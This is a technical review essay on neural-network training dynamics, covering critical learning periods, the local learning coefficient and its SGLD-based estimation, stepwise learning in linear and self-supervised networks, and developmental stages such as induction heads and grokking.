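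This is good evidence that networks learn useful features in the first few epochs, though it doesn't identify them. They may include simple statistics, because when Belrose and colleagues edited images to change their mean and covariance, one network's answer still often changed after 1,024 training steps. VGG-16 lost its barrier at almost the same point, with the same batch size. This may be a coincidence, since the networks were different, but a run's final region could be fixed while the network still relies heavily on simple statistics.

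Networks in the same region can still classify images differently. Fort and colleagues found that child networks with no loss barrier between them disagreed on some test images, but disagreed less the later they had split from the parent.

### Blurred images and critical periods

All these experiments leave the content of the training data unchanged. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) changed it temporarily to see whether the network could recover. They based the experiment on the medical finding that a cataract in infancy can permanently weaken an eye's vision, even after surgeons remove the cataract.

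A convolutional network trained first on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them to 8 pixels square and enlarging them back to 32, then on clear images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and in the worst case it made three times as many errors as one trained only on clear images. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none later.

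The controls make the result more convincing. Turning the images upside down for a time, or shuffling the labels, did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did some, but less than blurring them. The researchers think this is because the network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail to find. The effect also appeared in a ResNet and in a network for handwritten digits. It appeared with a constant step size too, so it isn't caused by the step size shrinking during training.

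To look for a cause, Achille and colleagues measured the *Fisher information* of the weights, or how much the network's predictions change when the weights change slightly. They added it up over all the weights:

tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where x is a training image, y is a class drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities, and E is the average over both. In normal training, the total rose steeply and then fell once accuracy began to level off. The network's vulnerability to blur rose and fell at about the same time. The researchers inferred that the network first builds strong connections and then prunes the redundant ones, after which it can no longer reorganise.

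A simpler explanation for the fall is that the network may have become more confident, which can lower the Fisher total even if no connection weakens. For a classifier with two classes, the Fisher information about its output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Cohen and colleagues gave much the same explanation for a drop in sharpness that they saw late in training with the usual classifier loss. Like sharpness, the Fisher total also depends on how the weights are scaled.

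Comparing Fisher information across layers is more informative than measuring the total. In normal training, the middle layers held most of it. After 100 epochs of blur, the last layers held a larger share, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images became clear. When the blur ended sooner, the balance partly recovered. Unlike the other measurements in this section, this comparison shows which layers were damaged, but it doesn't show which features are missing. A researcher could find out by testing the middle layers for edge and curve detectors after blurs of different lengths.

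The critical period lasts much longer than the few epochs it takes for the barrier between copies to disappear. The networks and step sizes differed, so the timings aren't strictly comparable. But the order of a network's data may well stop affecting which region of weight space it settles in long before the network loses the ability to adapt to different data.

### Mapping many runs at once

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained each network with 40 seeds and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and how widely they varied. They then fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that each run moves through a small number of hidden states. Each state has its own typical values for the 14 statistics and its own probabilities of leading to each of the other states. They inferred the states from the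 data, with a penalty for unnecessary ones. The fitted model gives a map of the routes that runs take through training.

All 40 runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took the same route through training, and so did 40 runs of a simpler network on MNIST. When the researchers removed the ResNet's residual connections and its batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, the runs split between two routes at the start. Runs on the faster route reached 40% accuracy after 3,530 steps on average, while those on the slower route needed 7,260. The slower route passed through what Hu and colleagues call a *detour* state, which some runs skip and which is associated with slower learning in the runs that visit it.

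Small transformers normally took several different routes to learning modular addition (clock-style arithmetic). With a normalisation layer and smaller batches, they all took the same route and learned about 30 times faster. Whether runs take different routes seems to depend at least as much on the training method as on the task.

Time spent in each state accounted for 90% of the variation in learning speed among the modified ResNets, but the two quantities are bound to be related, because a run that makes no progress for thousands of steps will spend many checkpoints in whichever state describes a stalled network. The team also never moved a run into or out of a detour while keeping the network and training method the same, so they haven't shown that the detour causes the delay.

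The states also may not be developmental stages. In the standard ResNet, the weights grew steadily from one state to the next, and a model that has to use separate states will divide even a smooth path into pieces. Runs on the same route can also develop differently inside. If fur detectors came before curve detectors in one run and after them in another, 14 statistics of the weights might not show it.

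The map is better suited to picking out unusual runs for closer study. Twelve of the 40 modified ResNets entered the detour state, so a researcher who trained only five would have about a one in six chance of missing it.

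## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated?

Two networks that compute the same function can differ fiftyfold in sharpness, as the example with two weights a and b showed. In theory, the local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this problem. It measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights around a minimum shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that its weights can be set imprecisely and still give almost the lowest loss.

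In singular learning theory, a model is *regular* if different weights always give different functions and every small change to the weights affects the predictions. Other models, including neural networks, are *singular*. Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one set of weights and proposed a way to estimate it for large networks.

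### The volume around a minimum

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². Weights between −0.1 and 0.1 have a loss below 0.01, and this interval is 0.2 long. For a loss below 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 long. Lowering the limit on the loss by a factor of 100 shortens the interval by a factor of 10, so the length is proportional to the square root of the limit, and the exponent, 1/2, is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

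If the loss is w⁴, the same change in tolerance shortens the interval from 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of about 3.2. The exponent is now 1/4. This curve is flatter at the bottom, so more of the nearby weights remain acceptable as the tolerance shrinks.

In general, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε, V(ε) is approximately c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The logarithm disappears when m is 1, but it can remain where flat valleys cross. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct answer is always 0, its loss for an input of 1 is (ab)². This loss is 0 along both axes, and around the point where they cross, λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

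With two weights, V(ε) is an area. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc with area πε, so the LLC is 1. If w₂ has no effect and the loss is just w₁², the acceptable weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2.

| Loss | Volume of acceptable weights | LLC | Second derivatives at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100w² | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 200 |
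| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| w₁², with w₂ free between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 and 0 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | about 3.5ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 2 and 0 |

In a regular model with d weights, each weight adds 1/2 and the LLC is d/2. In a singular model it can be lower than d/2 but never higher. Twice the LLC is therefore a rough count of the weights that matter, though it may not be a whole number.

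The LLC, λ, can also be interpreted in terms of information. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. If the LLC is 200, each halving of an already small tolerance takes about 200 more bits.

### What the Hessian misses

The losses in the last two rows of the table have the same Hessian at the minimum, even though w₂ has no effect on the loss in one and affects it through its fourth power in the other. The LLC differs, at 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. The number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian shows how many directions are flat to second order, but not how flat they are. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer the LLC to Hessian statistics.

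The curvatures in the first two rows differ by a factor of 100, but the LLCs are equal because stretching a valley changes only the constant c, not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the weights that preserves the loss. For the loss (ab − 1)², the points a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 therefore both have an LLC of 1/2.

### The free energy formula

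The same volumes explain why a Bayesian learner's penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. With n training examples, a set of weights with average loss L has a likelihood of e^(−nL). Suppose the lowest loss in a region is L*. Weights whose loss exceeds L* by much more than 1/n contribute little, so the region's total likelihood is roughly e^(−nL*) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's *free energy*:

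F ≈ nL* + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. The full formula also has a term for the multiplicity and a remainder that does not grow with n.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and another has a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 20. The second fits the data better but is more complex.

| Training examples | Free energy of the simpler region | Free energy of the more complex region |
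|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 218.2 |
| 6,600 | 704.0 | 703.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 984.2 |

With 1,000 examples, the simpler region is more probable by a factor of about 10³⁶. The two regions are equally probable when 0.02n = 15 ln n, near n = 6,600, and above that the more complex region is more probable. This change is abrupt and is a phase transition in the strict sense. Around the crossing, each new example shifts the difference in free energy by about 0.018, so about 520 more examples move the odds from 100 to 1 for the simpler region to 100 to 1 against it.

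The terms left out of the short formula can move the crossing. If they added 10 to the free energy of the more complex region, the crossing would happen about 560 examples later.

The LLC also determines how fast a Bayesian learner improves with more data. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives Watanabe's result that the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With a learning coefficient of 231 and 50,000 examples, the excess is about 0.005.

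### From sampled losses to an estimate

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights around a checkpoint in a particular way and record how much the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/ln n.

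The formula follows from the way volume grows. Near a minimum, the volume of weights with an excess loss of about x is proportional to x^(λ−1). The sampler should visit each set of weights with a probability proportional to e^(−nβx), so it encounters an excess of x with a probability proportional to

x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx)

The average of this distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying it by nβ leaves λ.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ln n is about 10.82, so nβ is about 4,621. If the loss at a checkpoint is 0.02 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.07, the excess is 0.05 and the estimated LLC is 4,621 × 0.05, or about 231.

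Setting β to 1/ln n gives the 50,000 images the weight of only 4,621, so the sampler can move further from the checkpoint. Watanabe proved that with this choice, the estimate is correct on average as n becomes very large. His proof assumes ideal sampling from a bounded region around a true minimum.

### The sampler, step by step

The usual sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with added noise. It starts from the checkpoint's weights, w*, and repeats the following update:

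w_new = w + (h/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

As in ordinary training, the gradient ∇L comes from a random batch of images, and the first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss. The second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, with a strength set by γ. The program then adds to each weight a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with variance h, the sampler's step size.

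The noise pushes the weights uphill and the gradient brings them back. It keeps them from moving far in steep directions, but they can move a long way in flat directions without raising the loss, so flat directions add little to the estimate.

After several thousand steps, the program discards the early part of the chain, averages the remaining losses and applies the formula. It can reuse the batch losses it calculated for the gradients, so recording them requires no extra computation. The checkpoint does not change, and training can continue from it.

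In one set of experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a pull of γ = 1 and chains of 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images. Each estimate therefore required processing about 6.1 million images, or 123 passes through the training data, the same number as twelve of Jordan's fastest training runs. Across the 30 checkpoints in a run, estimation used twelve times as many images as training did.

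### Calibrating the sampler

Step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't move far enough in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors build up and the estimate is too high, or the calculation fails.

To choose a step size, Lau and colleagues borrow a check from an older sampler that rejects a proposed step when its numerical error is too large. They keep every step, but calculate how often the older sampler would have accepted them and aim for an average of 90–95%. A lower rate means the steps are too large. They advise increasing the step size in that case, but this contradicts their own explanation and is probably a slip.

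The chain must also be long enough for the loss to level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise at the end can mean the estimate is much too low. In their tests on linear networks and ResNet-18, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. If the pull is too weak, the weights may drift into a different region, and if it is too strong, it outweighs the gradient and the estimate no longer reflects the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ between 1 and 10 when chains go wrong.

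A short chain can make the LLC estimate depend on curvature, even though the LLC is supposed to remove that dependence. In a rough calculation with the ResNet-18 settings, treating each direction as a simple quadratic valley, every direction should contribute 0.5 to the estimate. By the end of the chain, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.46, but one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes only about 0.12. The pull is far too weak to have much effect within 3,000 steps, so the weights stay near the checkpoint mainly because the chain is short.

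### Tests against known answers

The exact coefficient is known for very few models, the largest of which are *deep linear networks*. These multiply their input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so its weights are highly redundant. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient.

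A network with two ten-by-ten matrices has 200 weights, so its LLC would be 100 if it were regular. The formula gives 50 if the function it has to learn uses all ten dimensions, 47 if it uses five, and 37.5 if the correct output is always zero. The coefficient falls as the function becomes simpler, even though the architecture stays the same.

Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights and compared their estimates with Aoyagi's formula. The estimates matched the formula closely across the whole range. The match was still good when they trained the network with SGD and measured it where training stopped, instead of starting from weights known to be optimal. In a small nonlinear network, SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step.

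They also tested whether rescaling the weights leaves the estimate unchanged, as it does the LLC itself. They multiplied one layer's weights by a constant and divided the next layer's by the same constant, and the estimate stayed the same for constants spanning eight orders of magnitude. But they had to adjust the sampler's step size separately for each layer using the rescaling factor they had applied, and in an ordinary network nobody knows the right factors in advance.

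The comparison with theory was also imperfect, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the optimal weights, while the estimate applies to one point, whose LLC could be higher. Furman and Lau expected the values to be close but could not be sure. They also left open whether the method is accurate for nonlinear networks, for which no exact values exist.

### Estimates for image classifiers

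Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries some of each update into the next), using five seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. The training loss could not have shown these differences because it fell to nearly zero in most runs. The 208 runs and their estimates took about 287 GPU-hours.

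The result is useful, but doesn't show that the LLC adds anything to older measures of flatness. High learning rates and small batches are also known to keep sharpness down. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator resembles earlier flatness measures, which add noise to the weights and record the rise in loss. It differs mainly because the noise in SGLD responds to the shape of the loss, and that advantage partly depends on running the chain for long enough.

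In another experiment, they trained a network with 1.86 million weights on MNIST 80 times with ordinary SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which is designed to look for broad low-loss regions. As expected, entropy-SGD gave lower estimates. The estimates were around 1,000 for both optimisers and varied little between runs, while a regular model of the same size would have an LLC of more than 900,000.

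A smaller study, *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models*, tested whether the estimate rises with the difficulty of the task. It used a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with about 120,000 weights. The first task was to tell 0s from 1s, the next added 2s, and so on up to all ten digits, with the same number of training images each time. The estimates, averaged over five runs, rose roughly linearly with the number of digits. For all ten digits, they were comparable to those of Lau and colleagues, whose networks were more than ten times larger.

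The convolutional network usually had the lower estimate, which makes sense if its design already contains some of what the other network has to learn. But the gap appeared only with more than five digits, and the author could not explain why, even after shuffling the order of the digits and repeating the experiment ten times. The author also found the sampler "finicky", and poor settings produced negative or very high values. Still, small vision models make this kind of test easy, because a researcher can change the difficulty of the task and keep almost everything else the same.

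### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss averaged over all possible data. A checkpoint halfway through training is not at any minimum, and even a finished network is at best near a minimum of the loss on its training images. The estimator still produces a number in both cases, but strictly speaking the LLC is undefined there.

Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimates are stable throughout training if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough, and that Lau and colleagues recovered the right values at the end of SGD runs. Both points are reasonable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, and the successful tests on SGD runs used linear networks that had trained for 50,000 steps. It is perhaps best to treat an estimate from early in training as a measure of how easily the loss rises around that checkpoint. Researchers can still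 compare these measurements over a run, and many do, but they can't rely on the theorems.

Negative estimates are the most obvious symptom of this problem. A volume cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks, so a true LLC is never negative. The estimate is negative if the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, which happens when the sampler continues to train the model. In the CIFAR-10 example, an average loss just 0.01 below the checkpoint's would give an estimate of −46.

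A negative estimate can also occur at a genuine minimum if the chain escapes to a region of lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows a chain doing this in a very small network. Smaller steps helped, but the chain then needed more of them. A shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the starting point can also prevent negative values, but the chain may then explore too little. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates from their ResNet-18 results by hand, and they say such cases were rare and made no difference to the curves. Researchers who do the same should report how many estimates they removed and at which checkpoints, since removing failures that cluster in one part of training could hide a real change.

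### How much the settings affect the answer

Even when nothing visibly fails, the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. In the toy model of superposition, the estimates ranked solutions in the order theory predicts, but correct absolute values were hard to obtain. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports a separate step size, pull and chain length for each experiment, all tuned for numerical stability. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings fixed on one network did not transfer to another, where the estimate was 157 with an uncertainty of 57. In the same paper, restricting the sampler to a single inactive unit gave a negative estimate.

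The estimation error may vary between checkpoints even when a researcher uses the same settings for all of them, and a newer benchmark makes it possible to check whether it does. The usual defense of the estimates is that only comparisons matter, which assumes the error is constant and so doesn't change the shape of the curve.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) closed the gap in the earlier tests by generating deep linear networks at points whose exact LLC could be calculated. Some points were as redundant as possible, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Others were more typical, but calculating their exact LLC was feasible only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

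Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. All of them could be accurate on average at some step size, but plain SGLD was accurate only where a significant share of its chains also broke down. Samplers that adapt the step size for each weight gave the best results. They recommend one of these, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which scales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. It worked over a wider range of step sizes and was better at putting networks in the right order. When the step size is too large, it gives impossible values, far above half the number of weights, so the researcher knows that something is wrong. On a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate values with no warning.

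The errors also depended on the kind of point. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most redundant points but was accurate at typical ones, where the adaptive samplers overestimated it. This weakens the argument that errors in the estimates are acceptable because only comparisons matter. If a network becomes more redundant during training, plain SGLD could exaggerate the fall in its LLC even with fixed settings. Repeating an estimate with a second sampler, or at half and double the step size, would show whether a change in the curve still appears.

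There is also no proof that any of these samplers should work. The standard proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this condition. They call the samplers' success in practice an open theoretical problem. Lau and colleagues also did not prove that replacing a hard boundary around the checkpoint with a gentle pull toward it gives the same coefficient.

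The benchmark also has a more basic limit, because it uses deep linear networks, where the LLC is always half the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy to be optimal. That rule fails for a loss of w⁴, which has one condition, w = 0, but an LLC of 1/4 rather than 1/2. The benchmark therefore covers models that are simpler than their number of weights suggests because they have fewer conditions than weights. It leaves out models that are simpler because the loss rises more slowly than quadratically in some directions, as w⁴ does near zero. Nonlinear networks may well contain such directions, and nobody knows how accurate the estimates are when they do.

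### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data. An ordinary training run updates a single set of weights by passing repeatedly over a dataset of fixed size. The formula doesn't imply that the run will reach the simpler region first, or that it will move to the more complex one after 6,600 images or any particular number of steps.

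Hoogland and colleagues accept this and use Bayesian learning only as an analogy to motivate their measurements. Lau and colleagues similarly write that the LLC's influence on which solution a learner favours has been established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also holds for SGD. Experiments therefore have to test whether changes in the LLC coincide with real changes in a network.

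The LLC still describes the loss around a checkpoint, however the weights got there, because the volume of nearly optimal weights is a geometric property that doesn't depend on Bayesian learning. But the theory can't predict where training will go next unless the learner is Bayesian.

A related objection, from the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, concerns the word "simple". A solution has a low LLC if many nearby weights implement it, so to say that Bayesian learners favour simple solutions in this sense is close to a tautology. It doesn't explain why networks learn functions that people would call simple. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example in which the two meanings come apart. A model with one weight w computes

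f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where the LLC is 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where it is only 1/16. By this measure, the random table is the simpler solution. The authors consider the example contrived and hope that in neural networks the two kinds of simplicity usually agree, but that is a conjecture. For now, a lower LLC means simpler for this particular architecture, and a comparison between a ResNet and a vision transformer needs more caution than one between two checkpoints of the same ResNet.

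### Compression as a separate check

If a solution needs little precision, rounding its weights heavily should do little harm. To keep the loss below 0.0001, a weight with loss w² must be accurate to within 0.01, but a weight with loss w⁴ needs to be accurate only to within 0.1, which saves about 3.3 bits.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this intuition into a theorem about messages. A sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. The sender first describes a set of weights and then sends the data in a code based on that network's predictions. Describing the weights more precisely makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. The best balance is to specify them just well enough to keep the excess loss at around 1/n. There is then a code whose total length exceeds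 that of an ideal code by

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

plus an amount that does not grow with n. For a coefficient of 231 and 50,000 images, the first term comes to 2,500 in natural units, or about 3,600 bits.

They then tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At many checkpoints, they compressed the model until its loss had risen by a set amount, then compared the amount of compression with the model's estimated LLC. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed models by rounding weights to fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

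This agreement is valuable because no one knows the true LLC of a large transformer to check estimates against. But the two methods are not fully independent, since both disturb the weights and measure how the loss changes. Many quantities also change steadily during training and would correlate for that reason alone. Most of this validation work comes from the fairly small group of researchers who developed the LLC estimator.

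Compression would be an easy check to add to experiments on image classifiers. A researcher could round a small network's weights and run it on 10,000 test images. One of the ResNet-18 estimates uses more than 500 times as many images, and its sampler also needs gradients. The researcher could repeat the check at a dozen levels of rounding for every checkpoint, then run the sampler only at the checkpoints where the result changes.

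## Does structure form in sudden stages?

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at every step, but the loss often stays level for a long time and then drops. Two weights are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct answer is s times the input, so the best weights have ab = s. While b is close to zero, changing a hardly affects the output, so the gradient for a is tiny, and vice versa. If both start small, they grow slowly at first, but each makes the other grow faster. The product ab therefore rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches s.

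### Why a small start produces steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out the whole curve for a linear network with two layers of weights. Such a network learns its task as a set of *modes*. A mode is a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated. Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, which is ab in the example. If a and b start out equal, then

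τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time and τ depends on the step size. This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of food. Its solution, for a starting value u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The table shows how much of a strong mode (s = 4) and a weak one (s = 1) the network has learned at different times, with τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001 for both.

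| Time | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The strong mode rises from 10% to 90% between times 0.76 and 1.31, and by then the network has learned just over 1% of the weak mode. The weak mode makes the same rise between 2.35 and 4.55. The squared error, (s − u)² summed over both modes, starts at about 17, drops to about 1, stays near there for a while and then falls to 0. The second drop is a seventeenth of the total, so it would be easy to miss on a graph of the whole run.

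Starting from smaller weights makes the steps look sharper because it lengthens the wait before each rise without making the rise faster. If u₀ is one millionth, the weak mode doesn't reach 10% until time 5.81, but it still takes 2.20 to go from 10% to 90%. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) points out that these transitions can be arbitrarily sharp, which is true in the sense that the rise can be arbitrarily short compared with the wait before it.

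A linear network with only one layer of weights has no such steps, because it learns every mode along the same curve, 1 − e^(−t/τ). Both modes would be half learned at time 0.69. The steps come from two layers that depend on each other.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and modes that don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a linear network with small random initial weights and a network with a nonlinear function between its layers, and both followed the predicted curves reasonably well. They warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

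Their later paper applies the theory to a network that learns facts about living things. Broad distinctions explain more of the data than fine ones, so they have stronger modes. The network first separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. When it has learned what animals have in common but not how birds differ from fish, it begins to predict that salmon can fly, though nothing in its data says so. The error disappears once it learns the finer distinction. An image classifier could do something similar, so a temporary rise in one kind of error doesn't mean that the network has formed a structure and later lost it.

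### Steps in image networks trained without labels

The clearest steps in image networks come from self-supervised learning, where a network trains without class labels. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) begins with a method called Barlow Twins, in which the network turns each of two crops of a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The loss is low when each number agrees between the two crops and is uncorrelated with the other numbers.

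For a linear network, the loss splits into separate terms:

L = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ)²

Here λⱼ measures how far the network has learned direction j of its embedding. When each λⱼ starts near 0, it rises to 1 along an almost logistic curve, and the network first learns the directions on which the two crops agree most strongly. Simon and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of crops from CIFAR-10 with a ten-dimensional embedding. As predicted, the loss started near 10 and fell in steps of about 1.

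They then trained ResNet-50s on STL-10, another dataset of small photographs, with Barlow Twins and two other self-supervised methods, SimCLR and VICReg. With small initial weights and a small learning rate, learning again happened in separate steps, each of which lowered the loss and added one dimension to the embedding. Although the theory covers only the final embedding, they saw steps in the hidden layers at the same times.

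The steps were less distinct with standard initial weights and learning rates. Directions still divided into a group that had grown and a group that had not, with few in between, but in two of the three methods the network seemed to learn a few directions at a time. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

This is good evidence because the networks and training settings were close to those used in practice. Its relevance to developmental interpretability is limited, though, because a new direction in an embedding is not necessarily a feature such as a wheel, let alone a circuit. The theory was also poor at predicting from the untrained network which directions a ResNet would learn. Even when computed from the trained network, its predictions captured only a little over half of the space that the embeddings occupied. The result also may not carry over to classifiers. In the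 linear model, the steps come from the self-supervised loss and appear even with a single layer of weights, so they are not evidence that training with labels also produces steps.

### Polygons in a toy model

A small artificial network makes it possible to compare training with Bayesian learning directly. The *toy model of superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, has to squeeze several inputs through a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* uses a version with six inputs, only one of them active at a time, and two hidden units. Its output is

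f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W has a column of two numbers for each input. The columns can be drawn as six arrows on a page, and in many of the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the pentagon solution, the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth. In the hexagon solution, it represents all six.

The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 vs. 0.069) but a higher LLC (8.5 vs. 7). The LLC is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three more numbers, two for its arrow and one for its bias, and each adds 0.5.

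A Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the pentagon when it has little data and the hexagon when it has more. The free energy formula predicts that this change, a phase transition in the strict sense, happens at about 600 examples. Posterior samples for datasets of many sizes, with ten datasets for each size, showed the change between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

Runs of SGD also moved through polygon solutions. The loss stayed level near the values of known solutions, then dropped, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. In one set of runs, the researchers started close to a square with high loss to make these moves easier to see. But they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the change that stands out most in the Bayesian experiment. They think it may happen too rarely to have turned up.

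### Induction heads and the stages of small transformers

Induction heads are the best-known example of sudden learning in language models. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head helps the model predict "Potter". It relies on a previous-token head in a different layer, which records the token that came before each one. Neither head can make this prediction alone, much like a and b in the two-weight network. Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of induction heads to a sudden improvement in how well models use earlier text.

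Hoogland and colleagues followed this process in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated the LLC throughout training, placed a stage boundary wherever its curve levelled off, and looked for changes in the model within each stage. They did the same with a transformer of about 50,000 weights that is given pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and must predict the next answer.

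| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Begins to use word position and learns common short phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
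| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

Similar stages appeared with other seeds. The two late regression stages are the best argument for measuring the LLC. During these stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusual ones, so the ordinary test loss did not reveal the decline, but the LLC fell markedly. Hessian statistics for the same model did not show clear boundaries between stages.

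These stages are not sudden, however. The stage in which induction heads formed lasted as long as all the training before it. The heads that would later form the induction circuit had also begun to change earlier, during the second stage, when they started to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal state. This happened before the researchers could measure any related change in the model's outputs or attention.

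It is also hard to judge how closely the LLC boundaries match changes in the model. Hoogland and colleagues looked at many measurements, and something is likely to change during almost any long stretch of early training. A useful control would be to place boundaries at random and count how often they line up with such changes.

*Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking* (2024) found that a network learning addition and multiplication together does not have a separate LLC stage for each. Changing the mix of problems changed when the LLC began to fall, but the curve kept a similar shape.

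Some structure is also temporary. Carroll and colleagues found that regression transformers trained on a moderately varied set of tasks first learn a general method, then replace it with one specialised to those tasks.

### Grokking, and how to produce it on MNIST

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks that learn algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, while test accuracy stays low for a long time and then climbs.

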